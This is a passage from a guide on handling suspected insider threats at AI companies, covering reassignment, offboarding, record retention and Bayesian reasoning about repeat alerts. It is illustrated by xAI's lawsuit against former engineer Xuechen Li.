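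The company can also show its confidence in her by making her one of the people who approve others' access. Brian Kelley's teaching at the CIA similarly showed the agency's confidence in him, though not everyone will want their own case used as a lesson.

If the team still isn't working well together after a few months, Ruth should be able to choose whether to move to another one with the same pay and access. If the company moves her against her will, it is acting on a rumour that the evidence didn't support. Keeping her in a team that avoids her isn't much better, and under the critical-path model it adds a stressor.

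### Reassignment

Reassignment means a long-term role without access to the weights, such as building tests that run through an interface or working on a public product. It suits someone who asks for it, or a case like the earlier one in which deleted logs left an important question unanswered. In that case, the chance that the flagged engineer is a threat stays near 4 per cent, because the inquiry had little chance of finding anything.

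The formula for restrictions helps here too. Suppose that permanently moving an engineer would cost her and the company a total of $2 million if she were innocent, and would avert an expected loss of $100 million if she were a threat. The move is then justified if the probability that she is a threat is above about 2 per cent. The case with missing logs is above that threshold, but an engineer whom a proper inquiry did not incriminate is below it, at 0.8 per cent, and should get her access back.

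Reassignment can be unfair even when pay stays the same. The most prestigious work at an AI company is on its newest models, and a researcher who can't work on them may go years without a promotion. A manager can also use a transfer to get rid of somebody without proving anything, by calling it a business decision. The company should suspect a hidden punishment when nobody has written down the reason for the move, when it has no review date, or when no colleague at the researcher's level would take the new job unless they had also been flagged. After a year, comparing her pay rises and promotions with those of her former team would show whether the move had hurt her career. She should be able to challenge it through the appeal described earlier.

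The company should hold the review every six months to decide whether the unanswered question still matters. It no longer matters if, for example, the engineer was suspected of copying a model that the company has since published.

### Leaving the company

When a company dismisses someone with access to model weights, an administrator should remove her access a few minutes before the dismissal meeting. If her access ends the day before, she will learn of her dismissal from a failed login, and if it ends after the meeting, she will have time to act on her anger. Someone she knows should tell her in private, give her the reasons in writing and let her collect her things without a guard escorting her past her colleagues.

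Employees choose when to announce a resignation, so anyone who wants to take files can do it before telling a manager, and removing access that day won't recover them. The company should still remove direct access to weights from everyone who resigns, whether or not a concern has been raised about them, so that losing access doesn't imply suspicion. On the same day, an investigator should search the past year of logs for unusual transfers. If the search takes half a day, it costs about $2,000 at the earlier rate of $4,000 a working day.

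The employee then returns her laptop, badge and hardware keys. The company should copy the laptop's disk before giving the laptop to somebody else, since the copy may be the only evidence if a question comes up later. Companies often ask leavers to delete work files from their own devices, but this also destroys the record of what they had and where they sent it. If an inquiry is open, the company should ask her to keep everything on her devices as it is until a specialist has copied it.

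The exit interview should cover any accounts, AI agents and scheduled jobs still active under the employee's name. It should also cover her duty to keep the company's secrets, which continues after she leaves, and the interviewer should explain that this duty doesn't prevent a protected disclosure. She should have a chance to raise any security concerns, because people who are leaving often speak more freely. If the company dismissed her, a neutral person should hold the interview a few days later, and she should be free to refuse it.

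If an employee resigns during an inquiry, the company should finish it anyway. Otherwise, an innocent employee leaves under suspicion, and the company never learns what a guilty one took.

### xAI and Xuechen Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. Li was one of its first 20 or so engineers and worked on its model Grok. The dates below come from xAI's *Complaint* (2025) and are allegations.

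| Date in 2025 | What xAI alleges |
|---|---|
| 23 and 25 July | Li received about $7 million from two sales of his xAI shares |
| 25 July | He copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage |
| 28 July | He resigned |
| 1 August | On his last day, he signed a certificate that he had returned all xAI's documents |
| 11 August | xAI found the copying in a routine review of its security logs and wrote to him |
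| 14 and 15 August | With his lawyer present, he admitted taking the files and hiding it |
| 19 August | His planned first day at OpenAI |

If these dates are right, xAI noticed the copying two weeks after Li resigned. A search on the day he resigned would have had to go back only three days, and he would still have been an employee with a company laptop. xAI alleges that he had deleted logs and renamed files, but its security software had recorded the transfer.

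xAI argues that the signed certificate induced it to let him leave "without any further investigation". That may help its claim of fraud, but it also shows the danger of accepting a signature in place of a check. Linwei Ding had signed a similar statement for Google.

The company then tried to settle the matter by agreement. On 18 August, Li authorised its experts to copy his devices and accounts. xAI says he left out the password for the most important account, having changed it a week earlier, and said he couldn't remember it. The company sued ten days later.

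On 2 September, a judge ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days and to list every place where he had kept xAI's confidential information. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that its files were deleted. He could not delete anything himself in the meantime. The order was due to expire on 7 October unless the court or the parties extended it.

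Li's defence has so far rested mainly on his right not to incriminate himself, since federal investigators were also looking into the matter. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that his lawyer conceded that the judge would issue an order but objected that parts of it might violate that right. The judge gave him a day to identify the parts he refused to obey. According to heise's *AI secrets*, the lawsuit and an FBI investigation were both still under way in June 2026, and no court had yet decided whether Li had taken trade secrets.

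OpenAI withdrew its job offer, and Li never worked there. The law firm Beck Reed Riden explains in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that keeping Li out of OpenAI may have hurt xAI's separate lawsuit against the company, because xAI could no longer argue that OpenAI had used anything he took. The judge dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without leave to amend. She held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

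Even a company that gets further in court will struggle to prove that a rival used its secrets, because outsiders can rarely trace a stolen file's influence on a finished model. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case about self-driving cars in which an expert got around this problem by testifying that nobody could have developed the rival's technology independently in ten weeks. A similar argument would be harder to make for a language model because AI companies release new abilities so often.

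California also makes it hard to keep a former employee away from a rival. Its courts reject "inevitable disclosure", under which an employer can sue because someone in a similar new job is bound to use what she knows. Beck Reed Riden adds that merely possessing a trade secret isn't misappropriation there. An AI company in San Francisco therefore has to take most of its precautions before an employee leaves.

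A company can get more time with a paid notice period. The engineer stays on the payroll for, say, three months, without access to the weights and without starting her new job. Li planned to start at OpenAI 22 days after he resigned. With three months' notice, he would still have been an employee when xAI discovered the copying. For an engineer paid $1 million a year, three months costs $250,000. At the rate of progress described earlier, the methods she knows would also need about 30 per cent more computing than the newest ones by the time she started her new job.

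Employees in California can usually quit without notice, so the company would have to make staying attractive, for instance by letting their shares continue to vest. Offering this to everybody would be wasteful, but offering it only to the few people who know the most about a new model may be cheap.

### What stays on file

The company needs to keep records of some old flags because a pattern may show only when somebody sees several incidents together, as in Jack Teixeira's case. But if it keeps every suspicion on file forever, long-serving staff will eventually look worse than new ones. The periods below are suggestions, and local employment law or a pending lawsuit may require longer ones. In Europe, the company also has to delete personal data it no longer needs.

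| How the flag ended | What to keep | How long after closure |
|---|---|---|
| Disproved | A short note with the harmless explanation | One year |
| Unproven | The evidence, the open questions, the decision and any dissent | Three years |
| Confirmed | The full file | While the person works there, and afterwards for as long as a legal claim is possible |

Somebody outside the investigating team should hold the case files. The employee under investigation should be able to read the outcome and add a reply, and a panel or adjudicator may need the file in a later case. Her manager doesn't need it for a promotion decision, and monitoring software should never raise her risk score because of a flag the company has disproved.

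Investigators should ignore a disproved flag if the same person is flagged again. Once they know that Ruth's files were test data for a supplier, the first alert is no longer evidence that she is a thief. A similar new alert would put the chance that she is one at about 4 per cent, as it would for anyone else.

Companies should take an earlier unproven flag into account when a new alert arises. If one inquiry has found nothing against the engineer, the probability of guilt is 0.8 per cent. A new, independent alert with a likelihood ratio of 40 raises this to about 24 per cent, or to only about 6 per cent if two independent inquiries had found nothing the first time.

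These figures are too high if the alerts share a cause, or if the company is still watching her more closely than her colleagues. Closer monitoring produces more false alarms. If it doubles the rate at which harmless behaviour sets off an alert, from 2 to 4 per cent, the likelihood ratio falls to 20 and the 24 per cent probability falls to about 14 per cent.

The investigator should assess the second flag and write down what it shows before opening the old file. Someone who reads the old suspicion first will probably see the new event as confirmation, even if it has an ordinary explanation.
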